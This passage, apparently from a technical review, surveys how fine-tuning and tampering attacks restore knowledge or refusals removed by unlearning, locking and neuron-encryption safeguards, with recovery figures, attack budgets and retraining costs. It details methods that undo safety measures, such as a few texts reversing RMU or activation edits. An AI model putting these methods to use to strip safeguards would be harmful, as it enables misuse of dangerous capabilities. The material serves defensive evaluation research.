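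All three models learned the first half perfectly within a few passes through the data, at similar speeds. After 100 passes, none could recall a single fact from the other half. The model that had all 400 biographies stored in its weights did no better than the two that had never seen them.

This is good evidence that the lock protects stored secrets. Training a password-locked model on some MMLU questions also restored its answers to others. If the TLM's lock had worked the same way, training on half of the biographies should have brought back at least some of the other half.

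The test was also easy because invented facts can't be inferred from one another. Knowing that one fictional person is a doctor who likes swimming doesn't help anyone guess the next person's salary. Skills do generalize, so someone who studies a few hundred programs gets better at writing programs they have never seen. An attacker who wants a model that can write malware can therefore try to teach it with other examples, without extracting the developer's version of that skill.

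The results for the first half of the biographies suggest that the lock would not hinder learning, since the public model learned those facts about as quickly as the other two models. The researchers did not report a similar attack on Spanish or instruction-following, which would have better tested whether an attacker could restore a skill. Anyone could presumably teach the public model Spanish from ordinary Spanish text.

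They also tested what happens if part of the key leaks, by applying random portions of it, with 100 attempts at each size. Recall stayed close to zero until more than 90% of the swaps were in place. An attacker might still be able to find the key piece by piece, because a finer measure than recall might show progress sooner. The researchers list a systematic search for the key among the attacks they did not try.

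The published weights give some information about the key, because the locked neurons tended to have smaller weights than the others after private training. An attacker who knew how many units were locked could use this to identify about 54% of them in the biography model. The best such attack on the three-level model found about 41%. This narrows the search for the key, but the attacker would still have to work out which units to swap with which.

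### Definitions, proofs and failed attacks

A TLM has an enormous number of possible keys, but this alone doesn't make the lock secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet puzzle-solvers break it by counting how often each letter occurs. An attacker might be able to work out a TLM's key in a similar way, from the sizes of the locked weights.

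To judge a lock, researchers first need to define what counts as breaking it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, offer definitions for companies that want people to run a model on their own machines without obtaining its original weights. The developer turns the original weights *W* into a released version *W*′. The scheme is correct if both versions give the same results, within a small tolerance. Its security depends on which of these games an attacker can win:

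| Security property | What the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | *W*′ | Reconstructs *W* almost exactly |
| Efficient inference | *W*′ and an input | Gets the right output with less computation than *W*′ needs |
| Indistinguishability | *W*′ and two possible originals, trained on the same data | Tells which one *W*′ came from |

In the first two games, a scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. In the third, random guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

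2 · |Pr(correct) − ½|

and this has to be negligible.

Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of these properties. An attacker who recovered the original weights could run them at full speed or compare them with the two candidates. A scheme that is secure in either of the other senses must therefore also prevent any recovery that takes little computation. The reverse isn't true, because an attacker might find a faster way to run the released model without recovering the original weights.

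*Taylor Unswift* (2024) introduced one such scheme, TaylorMLP, which keeps the model's accuracy but slows the model down to discourage large-scale unauthorised use. On four tests, the released version of Mistral-7B averaged 46.0%, against 46.1% for the original. After fine-tuning, the released version's average fell to 7.8%, so the scheme seemed to prevent useful fine-tuning. But Yang and colleagues recovered over 99% of the protected weights in each of six models, for at most 22 cents of computing, so TaylorMLP fails all three definitions.

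The evidence that TaylorMLP resists fine-tuning was empirical. One attack failed, but a different one succeeded. The evidence for TLMs is also empirical, and the researchers say they have no cryptographic proof.

A reduction gives a stronger guarantee by proving that anyone who could break the lock could also solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve. SecNeuron's main theorem is a reduction, so it depends on the assumption that nobody will find a way to break the underlying ciphers. A lock with a short, reusable key can't be proven secure without such an assumption, because the proof would have to cover attackers with unlimited computing power, who could try every key.

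Yang and colleagues want developers to attack their own schemes even when they have a proof, because the implementation can differ from the design in the proof. The proof also has to cover the relevant attack, and none of Yang and colleagues' three definitions covers an attacker who retrains the released model to recover a locked ability. They all concern the original weights or the cost of running the model.

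A definition for misuse could use the same baseline as relearning tests, a similar model that never learned the task. Let *A*(*W*′, *b*) be the highest score on the locked task that an attacker with training budget *b* can reach from the published file, and *A*(*W*₀, *b*) the highest score from the baseline model. A good lock would keep

*A*(*W*′, *b*) − *A*(*W*₀, *b*) ≤ ε

for a small ε and every budget an attacker could afford. In the biography test, this difference was zero for one method of attack. But even a lock that met the condition against every attack would do nothing to lower *A*(*W*₀, *b*), the score an attacker can reach by teaching the ability from scratch.

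## How further training brings removed knowledge back

If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, teaching it that subject should take as much training as teaching a model that never learned it. Most unlearned models need far less. Experiments since 2024 show that the standard unlearning methods mainly hide knowledge and leave most of it in the weights. A few methods published in 2026 have resisted further training better, but only in their inventors' own tests and against small amounts of it.

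### Recalling facts the attacker never had

When an unlearned model's score rises during fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguish between the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The facts have to be independent, like the dates of unrelated events, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest. If the model then correctly answers questions about the remaining fifth, the fine-tuning can't have taught it those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

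This attack works because unlearning suppressed both groups of facts in the same way, so training the model to answer questions about one group tends to undo the suppression of the other.

Deeb and Roger define erasure strictly. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning method, the method has erased the answer only if

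I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Under this condition, nobody could work out from the unlearned weights which year appeared in the training texts.

For their main experiments they used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. The attacker fine-tuned on 628 facts for up to six passes, and 157 other facts served as the test. The measure was

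recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and all three sets of facts.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because lucky guesses count as recovered answers. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-option questions. Recovering 88% of that means scoring about 57%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores leaves 32 of the original 40 points, so the model has kept about 80% of its knowledge. Even when RMU was set so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, further training still brought back the historical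 years.

The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it invented birthdays, then tried to remove them by unlearning. RMU again left most of the information in place, but the recovery rate stayed below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same attack, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Tests that first teach a model new facts, as TOFU does with fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

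A high score on the held-out facts shows that the knowledge survived, but the test could miss surviving knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to suppress certain birthdays while still recalling others, but the attack quickly raised its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

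### A handful of examples

An attacker may be able to restore removed knowledge without using any dangerous material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten texts from the retain set, which excludes the dangerous topics. Its score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, and its general knowledge hardly changed. Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set had about the same effect.

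For comparison, Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions about the same subjects. Further training on ten texts from the retain set raised its biology score from 27.9% to 57.0%, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. NPO, the unlearning method that compares the model with its original version, was somewhat more resistant, with a score of 52.7% after the same training. After training on 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered fully.

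Some attacks did not change the weights. Łucki and colleagues removed some directions from the RMU model's activations as it ran, and it scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model. They also raised its score to 53.9% by placing a single prefix before the questions. These results weaken two earlier arguments for RMU. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method, had found that an automated prompt search failed on it, but Łucki and colleagues succeeded after adapting the search to unlearning. Li and colleagues also could not read the answers from the model's activations. Łucki and colleagues largely confirmed that result but still recovered the answers by other means, so failing to read answers from the activations is poor evidence that they were erased.

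In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP biology before unlearning. They saved models at several stages of training and tested 65 in all, each with five attacks through the prompt and six that changed its weights or activations.

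For seven of the eight methods, the strongest tampering attack raised the score to between 57% and 71%. Circuit breaking, which had the best balance of forgetting and general ability before the attacks, rose from 26% to 66%. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Their attackers sometimes trained the models on papers from the forget set, so a little of the gain could be new learning, but a model can learn little new material in 16 steps.

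Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack. A developer can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might extract, even if it never publishes the model's weights.

Research in 2026 confirmed these results for the older methods. Xiao and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B with a small set of cybersecurity questions. Gradient ascent had lowered the score from 57.6% to 25.1%, and fine-tuning on the other questions brought it back to 57.0%. After RMU, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 28.7% to 54.6%. K-FADE, the more precise method from February 2026, also failed to withstand fine-tuning. By contrast, GRAM models without the relevant module gained about as much in small recovery tests as filtered models, which had to learn the subject from scratch.

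### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, prepares a model for fine-tuning by simulating it. During training, the developer repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous ability returns. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. In outline, the training minimises

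L = average over attacks *A* of L_resist(*A*(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where *A*(θ) stands for the weights after attack *A*. The first term is low if the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous ability. The second protects performance on the retain set. The method can only prepare the model for attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and Deeb and Roger note that its inventors' own tests showed it was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

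TAR did best in Che and colleagues' comparison, where the strongest tampering attack raised its biology score only from 28% to 36%. But the TAR model could barely write, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of longer answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Its MMLU score also fell from 64% to 54%.

Damage alone does not seem to explain why the TAR model resisted the attack. The model trained with gradient difference wrote just as badly, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, yet its biology score went back up to 67%. TAR therefore seems to make recovery harder, but it harms the model's writing more than any developer of a general-purpose model would accept.

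### Changing the minor components

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why recovery is so quick. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. They found that unlearning mainly changes the activations along these dominant directions, and that fine-tuning often reverses over 90% of the change there. Changes in the remaining directions, the minor components, last longer. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change in direction *k* that an attacker reverses in *T* training steps is

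recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² *T*)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of the change in a dominant direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps would reverse only about 2%, and reaching 90% would take 1,000 steps.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method they published in May 2026, uses this difference. Before unlearning, the developer finds the average activation and the dominant directions on the forget set. An operation *P* then removes these from every activation vector, so that the loss depends only on the minor components. In the most successful version, the forget loss is

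L_forget = average over forget tokens of max(0, ⟨*P*h(*t*), *P*h₀(*t*)⟩ / ‖*P*h₀(*t*)‖²)

Here h(*t*) is a feed-forward layer's output for token *t*, and h₀(*t*) is the same layer's output in the original model. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The loss is zero when what remains of the new output is perpendicular to what remains of the original output, or points away from it.

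MCU does little by itself. When Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU, the cybersecurity score after the attack fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. It works much better together with CIR, the 2025 technique that removes widely shared directions from each training update:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: attacked | Biology: unlearned | Biology: attacked | MMLU (cyber / bio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
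| Original | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| New loss with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |
| New loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.7% / 64.5% |
| New loss with CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 65.3% / 64.9% |

The "new loss" is the formula above without *P*. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is an older technique that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. It did better than MCU in cybersecurity and worse in biology, so much of the improvement over RMU comes from the new loss and CIR, and it's less clear how much MCU adds. The explanation behind MCU has some direct support. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU.

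Unlike TAR, all these combinations kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge. In a different attack, Xiao and colleagues trained unlearned models to reproduce the original model's activations. This raised the cybersecurity score from 19.1% to 35.8% for the new loss with CIR, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when they added MCU. The attack requires the original model, so a real attacker would have no reason to use it, but it is a useful stress test.

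The evidence is limited. The held-out tests had about 40 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so a few answers can change the ranking. The attacker trained on only about 160 cybersecurity questions and 115 biology questions, although each run went through them 100 times. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models used about 305 million tokens of biology papers. Xiao and colleagues' results don't show how well MCU would withstand training on that scale, and they ran all the tests themselves.

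### Blocking new learning

Even perfect erasure wouldn't stop someone from teaching the subject again. Gradient sealing, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, is meant to make that harder too. It relies on the gates in the feed-forward layers of models such as Llama and Qwen. A gate multiplies its input *x* by its weights to get a number *u*, then passes *u* through a function φ. When someone fine-tunes the model, the change to the gate's weights is proportional to

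*c* · φ′(*u*) · *x*

where φ′(*u*) is the slope of the function and *c* depends on the rest of the network. At *u* = 0 the slope is 0.5, but at *u* = −4 its size is only about 0.05. If dangerous text gives a gate a strongly negative *u*, training on that text hardly changes the gate's weights.

The developer first needs to know which gates to seal. It fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample texts from the forbidden subject and looks for gates where *u* rises. It then discards the copy, goes back to the original weights and minimises

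L = L_forget + λₛ · L_seal + λᵣ · L_retain

L_seal = average over selected gates and forget tokens of max(0, *u* − τ)²

L_seal pushes *u* below a negative threshold, τ. The more obvious method, penalising the attacker's gradients directly, requires second derivatives, which take much more computation.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, using half of the WMDP documents for the defence and the other half for the attack. After 125 updates, or about a million tokens, the sealed model scored 34.1% in biology, compared with 65.4% for a model without any defence. In cybersecurity the scores were 30.2% and 43.8%. But ordinary RMU did almost as well, scoring 34.8% in biology after the same attack. Since Łucki and colleagues had almost completely reversed RMU with ten texts, this attack was probably too mild to tell a strong defence from a weak one.

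A second experiment tested whether sealing can stop a model from learning something new. The attacker tried to teach the models about the fictional TOFU authors, whom the models had never seen. The score was the average share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model could predict. Among attacked Llama-3.2-1B models that kept at least 90% of their general ability, the highest score was 27.9% with sealing and 50.1% without.

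Sealing gave no such protection to Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, when the attacker and the developer used different facts about the authors. After five training passes, the sealed model scored 92.9% and the undefended one 90.9%. When both used the same facts, sealing halved the score to 45.1%. The result with different facts matters more, because a real developer can't know which documents an attacker will use.

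Fine-tuning also reopens the gates. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average size of the slope on the attacker's texts by 23%, but after ten passes of the attack it was only about 6% below its original value. The defended models lost little general ability because each had to keep at least 95% of its original score before the attacks began. The sealed models could still learn economics from ordinary fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single training run by the method's inventors.

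### Hardened refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares resistance to tampering more broadly, but it tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they lack dangerous knowledge. Its results therefore show what happens when outsiders attack a safeguard systematically, but not how well unlearning works.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless data and changes to internal activations. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how willingly, specifically and convincingly the model helped with harmful requests.

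A careless attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to give useful answers. In one unrestricted search, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. Even with this limit, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

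One of the five used TAR, this time to protect refusals. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

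### Claimed and measured resistance

Whether a safeguard appears to work depends largely on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was 0.82 or higher with every defence they had tuned in this way, including Booster.

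Casper and colleagues found the same problem across the field, according to Hossain and colleagues. Papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps. Deeb and Roger found a similar weakness in RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching widely for good attack settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

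This gap is a reason for caution about the results for MCU and gradient sealing. It is also a reason for caution about the runs of up to 10,000 steps on filtered models, because O'Brien and colleagues were testing their own models. Filtering leaves no hidden knowledge for a stronger attack to uncover, but teaching a filtered model the subject may still take less training than the first tests suggest.

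The table below summarizes the main results. Only rows with the same letter can be compared, because the models, questions or attacks differ between groups. For example, RMU on Zephyr-7B scores 61.6% after the attack in group A but 34.8% in group D. The last column gives the share of the lost score that the attack restored, where the published figures are enough to calculate it.

| Group and study | Safeguard | Model | Attacker's budget | Original → protected → attacked | Loss recovered |
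|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Łucki and colleagues, biology | RMU | Zephyr-7B | 10 texts from the retain set | 64.4% → 29.9% → 61.6% | 92% |
| A | NPO | Zephyr-7B | Same | 64.4% → 29.5% → 52.7% | 66% |
| A | Refusal training | Zephyr-7B | Same | 64.4% → 27.9% → 57.0% | 80% |
| B: Che and colleagues, biology | Circuit breaking | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Strongest of six tampering attacks | 70% → 26% → 66% | 91% |
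| B | RMU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same | 70% → 26% → 57% | 70% |
| B | TAR (model barely fluent) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same | 70% → 28% → 36% | 19% |
| C: Xiao and colleagues, cybersecurity | Gradient ascent | Llama-3.1-8B | About 160 questions, 100 passes | 57.6% → 25.1% → 57.0% | 98% |
| C | RMU | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 57.6% → 28.7% → 54.6% | 90% |
| C | New loss with CIR and MCU | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 57.6% → 25.9% → 31.6% | 18% |
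| D: Li, Wang and colleagues, biology | RMU | Zephyr-7B | 125 updates, about 1 million tokens | 34.8% after attack (undefended: 65.4%) | Not available |
| D | Gradient sealing | Zephyr-7B | Same | 34.1% after attack (undefended: 65.4%) | Not available |
| E: Deeb and Roger, independent facts | Three unlearning methods | Llama 3 8B | 628 facts, up to six passes | Recovery rate of at least 88%, including guesses | Different measure |
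| F: Hossain and colleagues, refusal only | Five hardened versions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Nine attacks, 40 trials each | Worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 | Not a test of knowledge |

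## Whether further training can replace encrypted neurons

Researchers have attacked unlearned and filtered models with further training on as little as ten texts and as much as 305 million tokens. Wang and colleagues report no such attack on SecNeuron. They cite the 2¹²⁸ keys that someone would have to search to read the encrypted weights, but a user who trains replacements for the missing neurons doesn't need a key.

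### What the key protects

Suppose a hospital downloads OPT-6.7B with only programming locked, and therefore has to prune about 12% of the feed-forward neurons. Feed-forward layers hold roughly two thirds of this model's weights, so about 8% of the model is missing. The other 92% is unencrypted and still works as a language model on the permitted tasks, and the hospital can fine-tune it like any other pruned model.

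The fine-tuning doesn't have to reproduce the original weights, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For instance, each feed-forward layer of OPT-6.7B adds up the contributions of 16,384 neurons, so reordering the neurons changes the weight matrices but not the sum.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, build this into their definition of a successful attack. Their attacker doesn't try to recover every weight and wins by producing a substitute whose accuracy on the task satisfies

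accuracy(substitute) ≥ accuracy(original) − δ

where δ is the shortfall that the attacker will tolerate. For misuse, δ could be quite large, since a mediocre malware writer may be good enough.

Wang and colleagues never fine-tuned a partially decrypted model, so their scores for locked tasks measure performance without any attempt to restore it through further training.

This omission is surprising because researchers have run such tests on locked image classifiers for years. *Deep-Lock* (2020) cites an attack that fine-tuned models locked with an earlier scheme until they reached 82.4% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.5% on pictures of everyday objects. *Deep-Lock*'s own scheme resisted fine-tuning better when the attacker had a tenth of the original training data. *PrivDNN* (2026), which encrypts part of a network, also includes a recovery attack that needs far fewer labelled samples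 than earlier attacks.

### Missing weights and surviving neighbours

The best defense of SecNeuron is that its pruned weights are gone, whereas many unlearning methods leave the knowledge in the file. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge without removing it. A little further training can weaken the suppression, which would explain how training on ten texts could undo most of the effect of RMU. A partially decrypted model has no such suppression to weaken. If the missing neurons held the knowledge, the user has to rebuild it through training, which should take longer.

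On the other hand, relearning might be quick because much of what the locked task needs is still in place. The remaining neurons were trained alongside the missing ones throughout pretraining, some to provide their inputs and others to use their outputs. A user with permission for one task also receives every neuron that it shares with the locked task. The network may have spare parts too, as *Dissecting Language Models* notes that a "backup" part often takes over after pruning.

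Both arguments are inferences from how networks generally behave, not from experiments on encrypted neurons. They apply more to skills than to facts, because training on some facts needn't reveal others, as the biography test on Tiered Language Models showed.

### Relearning after neuron pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran what is probably the closest experiment on language models. They trained small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the original data.

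In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the pruning nearly destroyed the skill. The F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training set of about 204,000 tokens, and to 0.928 after eight. SecNeuron removes a much smaller share of the neurons than this pruning did.

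This is weak evidence against encryption because the experiment lacks a control. DistilBERT needed only three passes through the same data to learn the task and two to relearn it, so a model that had never seen the task might have done as well. Lo and colleagues did prune random neurons for comparison in DistilGPT2, which lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, and recovery took six to eight passes. Pruning the half chosen as place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385. That half therefore mattered less in DistilGPT2 than a random half, so we can learn little from how quickly the model recovered without it.

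Looking inside the models gave Lo and colleagues better evidence that the surviving neurons help. The neurons that took over place names had mostly responded to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began responding to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. The processing of place names also moved from the last layers towards the middle of the network, though Lo and colleagues describe this only as a tendency because the neurons varied a lot.

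Research on shrinking models gives a rough idea of how much surviving weights help in retraining. *Small LLMs* (2026) pretrained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the rest on 50 billion. Making the layers narrower gave a final loss of 2.47, compared with 2.70 for a model of the same shape trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. Removing whole layers instead gave a loss of 2.54, which was better than the 2.64 from training from scratch on 50 billion tokens but worse than the 2.49 from training from scratch on 250 billion.

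So pruned models keep a useful head start, but much of it must be ordinary knowledge of language, which a model that never learned the locked subject would also have. Neither study can show whether the surviving neurons keep anything more than that, which is the open question for encryption.

### Models with a hidden part

Some companies want customers to run a model on their own machines without being able to copy it. One solution is to hide part of the model in secure hardware, whose memory the machine's owner can't read. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could rebuild from the exposed part.

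Their attacker knows the model's architecture and all the exposed weights. The attack fills the hidden layers with random weights and then trains the whole model on 51,000 questions, using the original model's answers. With Llama2-7B this meant five passes over texts of at most 512 tokens, so no more than about 130 million tokens. Huang and colleagues then divided the rebuilt model's score by the original's:

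| Model | Hidden part | Share of weights | Average over 16 tests | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Last layer | 3.16% | 86.5% | 90.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama2-7B | First layer | 3.16% | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B | Everything | 100% | 25.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-70B | Last layer | 1.25% | 77.9% | 58.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama2-70B | First two layers | 2.5% | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-70B | Everything | 100% | 22.8% | 0% | 0% |

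The averages of 22% to 26% mostly reflect lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. So with the first layer hidden, the rest of Llama2-7B was useless to this attacker, even though it made up 97% of the model. Raising the number of questions to 500,000 brought the average to only 25.8% with the first layer hidden, but to 96.9% with the last layer hidden.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to lock part of a model. It held for two other attacks on Llama2-70B, including one in which the attacker could see the hidden layers' outputs. But hiding everything is a weak baseline, because it means training a model from random weights on at most a few hundred thousand questions. The attack failed at this budget but might still succeed with a larger one.

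Another difference is that a SecNeuron user starts with a working model, whereas an attacker facing a blank first layer starts with a broken one, because the blank layer garbles everything that later layers receive. Another of Huang and colleagues' tests is closer to SecNeuron's situation. When they hid only one small component of Llama2-7B's first layer, the attack recovered about 85% of the original score, compared with 22% when they hid the entire layer. SecNeuron never hides an entire layer from a user with permission for most tasks, although it removes neurons throughout the network.

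The position of the hidden layers also mattered, but the positions that worked differed between models, so a developer would have to test each one. In Llama2-7B, hiding any one layer before about the fourteenth gave good protection. In the smaller Phi-2, only hiding the first layers did. Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why early layers protect better, but it describes an infinitely deep network made only of attention layers, so it has little bearing on feed-forward neurons. By contrast, *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) found that encrypting only the first layer of an image classifier gave weaker protection against fine-tuning than encrypting more layers.

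The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study can learn from the complete model's answers, which a SecNeuron user doesn't have. This hardly matters for programming, since plenty of code is public, but it could matter a great deal for a subject with few public texts.

### Hiding the most important directions

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, spread the hidden part across the network instead. They split each protected weight matrix *W* into two:

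*W* = *W̃* + *L*

The developer withholds *L*, which contains the four directions in which the matrix has its strongest effect, and releases *W̃* to everyone. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, the withheld numbers equal about 0.2% of the size of the main network, but without them the pictures turn into noise.

Ahn and colleagues then fine-tuned the damaged generator for one pass through training sets of different sizes. They did the same with NNSplitter, an earlier method that obfuscates some of a model's weights. The scores measure how well the pictures match their captions, and the original model scores 0.267.

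| Training samples | NNSplitter | Loss recovered | LoREnc | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | – | 0.118 | – |
| 100 | 0.240 | 66% | 0.137 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 100% | 0.159 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 100% | 0.211 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 80% | 0.231 | 76% |

Training on 100,000 samples recovered three quarters of the loss, and the score was still rising, so Ahn and colleagues' conclusion that LoREnc consistently prevents meaningful recovery seems too generous. LoREnc is clearly better than NNSplitter, but it only slows recovery. It's hard to know how much the surviving weights contributed, because there is no generator trained from scratch for comparison.

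Zhou and colleagues studied schemes in which an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy multiplication on disguised weights, and a small secure chip removes the disguise from the results. Their attacker records the disguised weights, compares them with the public model the company started from, and fine-tunes the result on less than 1% of the task data. The attack produced close substitutes for models protected by several recent schemes. The disguises reorder, rescale or partly mask the columns of each weight matrix, but leave much of the columns' direction visible.

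AES leaves no such traces, so the comparison step would fail against properly encrypted neurons, and the attacker would have to rely on fine-tuning. The attacker might then do no better than someone who can only query the model. Zhou and colleagues' own improved disguise reduced the attacker to that level of accuracy on average, though they didn't try an attack designed for it. Such an attacker could still train a public model on the task.

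Secure hardware could stop a SecNeuron user from fine-tuning if the decrypted neurons never left it. Wang and colleagues suggest combining SecNeuron with such hardware. But Zhou and colleagues note that common secure chips lack the memory and speed to run a full language model, and a model that users can't read or modify has lost much of what makes open weights useful.

Based on these studies, fast recovery seems more likely than not for a broad skill such as programming. The strongest protection came from breaking the whole model, which SecNeuron is designed to avoid. However, this judgement is based on similar cases, most of which involve small models or images.

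### What a training run would cost

Suppose a user fine-tunes a model the size of OPT-6.7B on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. At six operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in a little over eight hours. At $5 an hour, that would cost just over $40. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would take at least 28 billion billion times as many operations, even if testing each key took only one operation.

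Nobody knows how many tokens the user would actually need. The table shows how the cost changes with the answer:

| Tokens | Where the number comes from | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Two passes in Lo and colleagues' experiment | 40 seconds |
| 130 million | Upper limit for Huang and colleagues' smaller attack on Llama2-7B | 3.6 hours |
| 300 million | The example above | 8.4 hours |
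| 30 billion | A hundred times the example | 35 days |

The first figure comes from a much smaller model and a narrow task, so it is probably far too low for programming. But a company or a well-funded group could complete even the longest training run, the last figure, in under nine hours with 100 accelerators. For a model like Gemma-2-27B, each run would take about four times as long.

A lock would have to raise these numbers by many orders of magnitude to make retraining as hard as breaking AES, and removing 8% of the weights can't do that. At best, it could force the user to teach the model the subject from scratch, which could still be a real obstacle where good training data is scarce.

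### The missing comparison

None of the studies above compares encrypted neurons with unlearning, filtering and module removal under the same attack. A fair test would use one model design and one harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. The experimenters would need five kinds of model:

- **Unlearned:** an ordinary model, trained on everything, from which they remove the subject with one older method and one of the more resistant methods from 2026.
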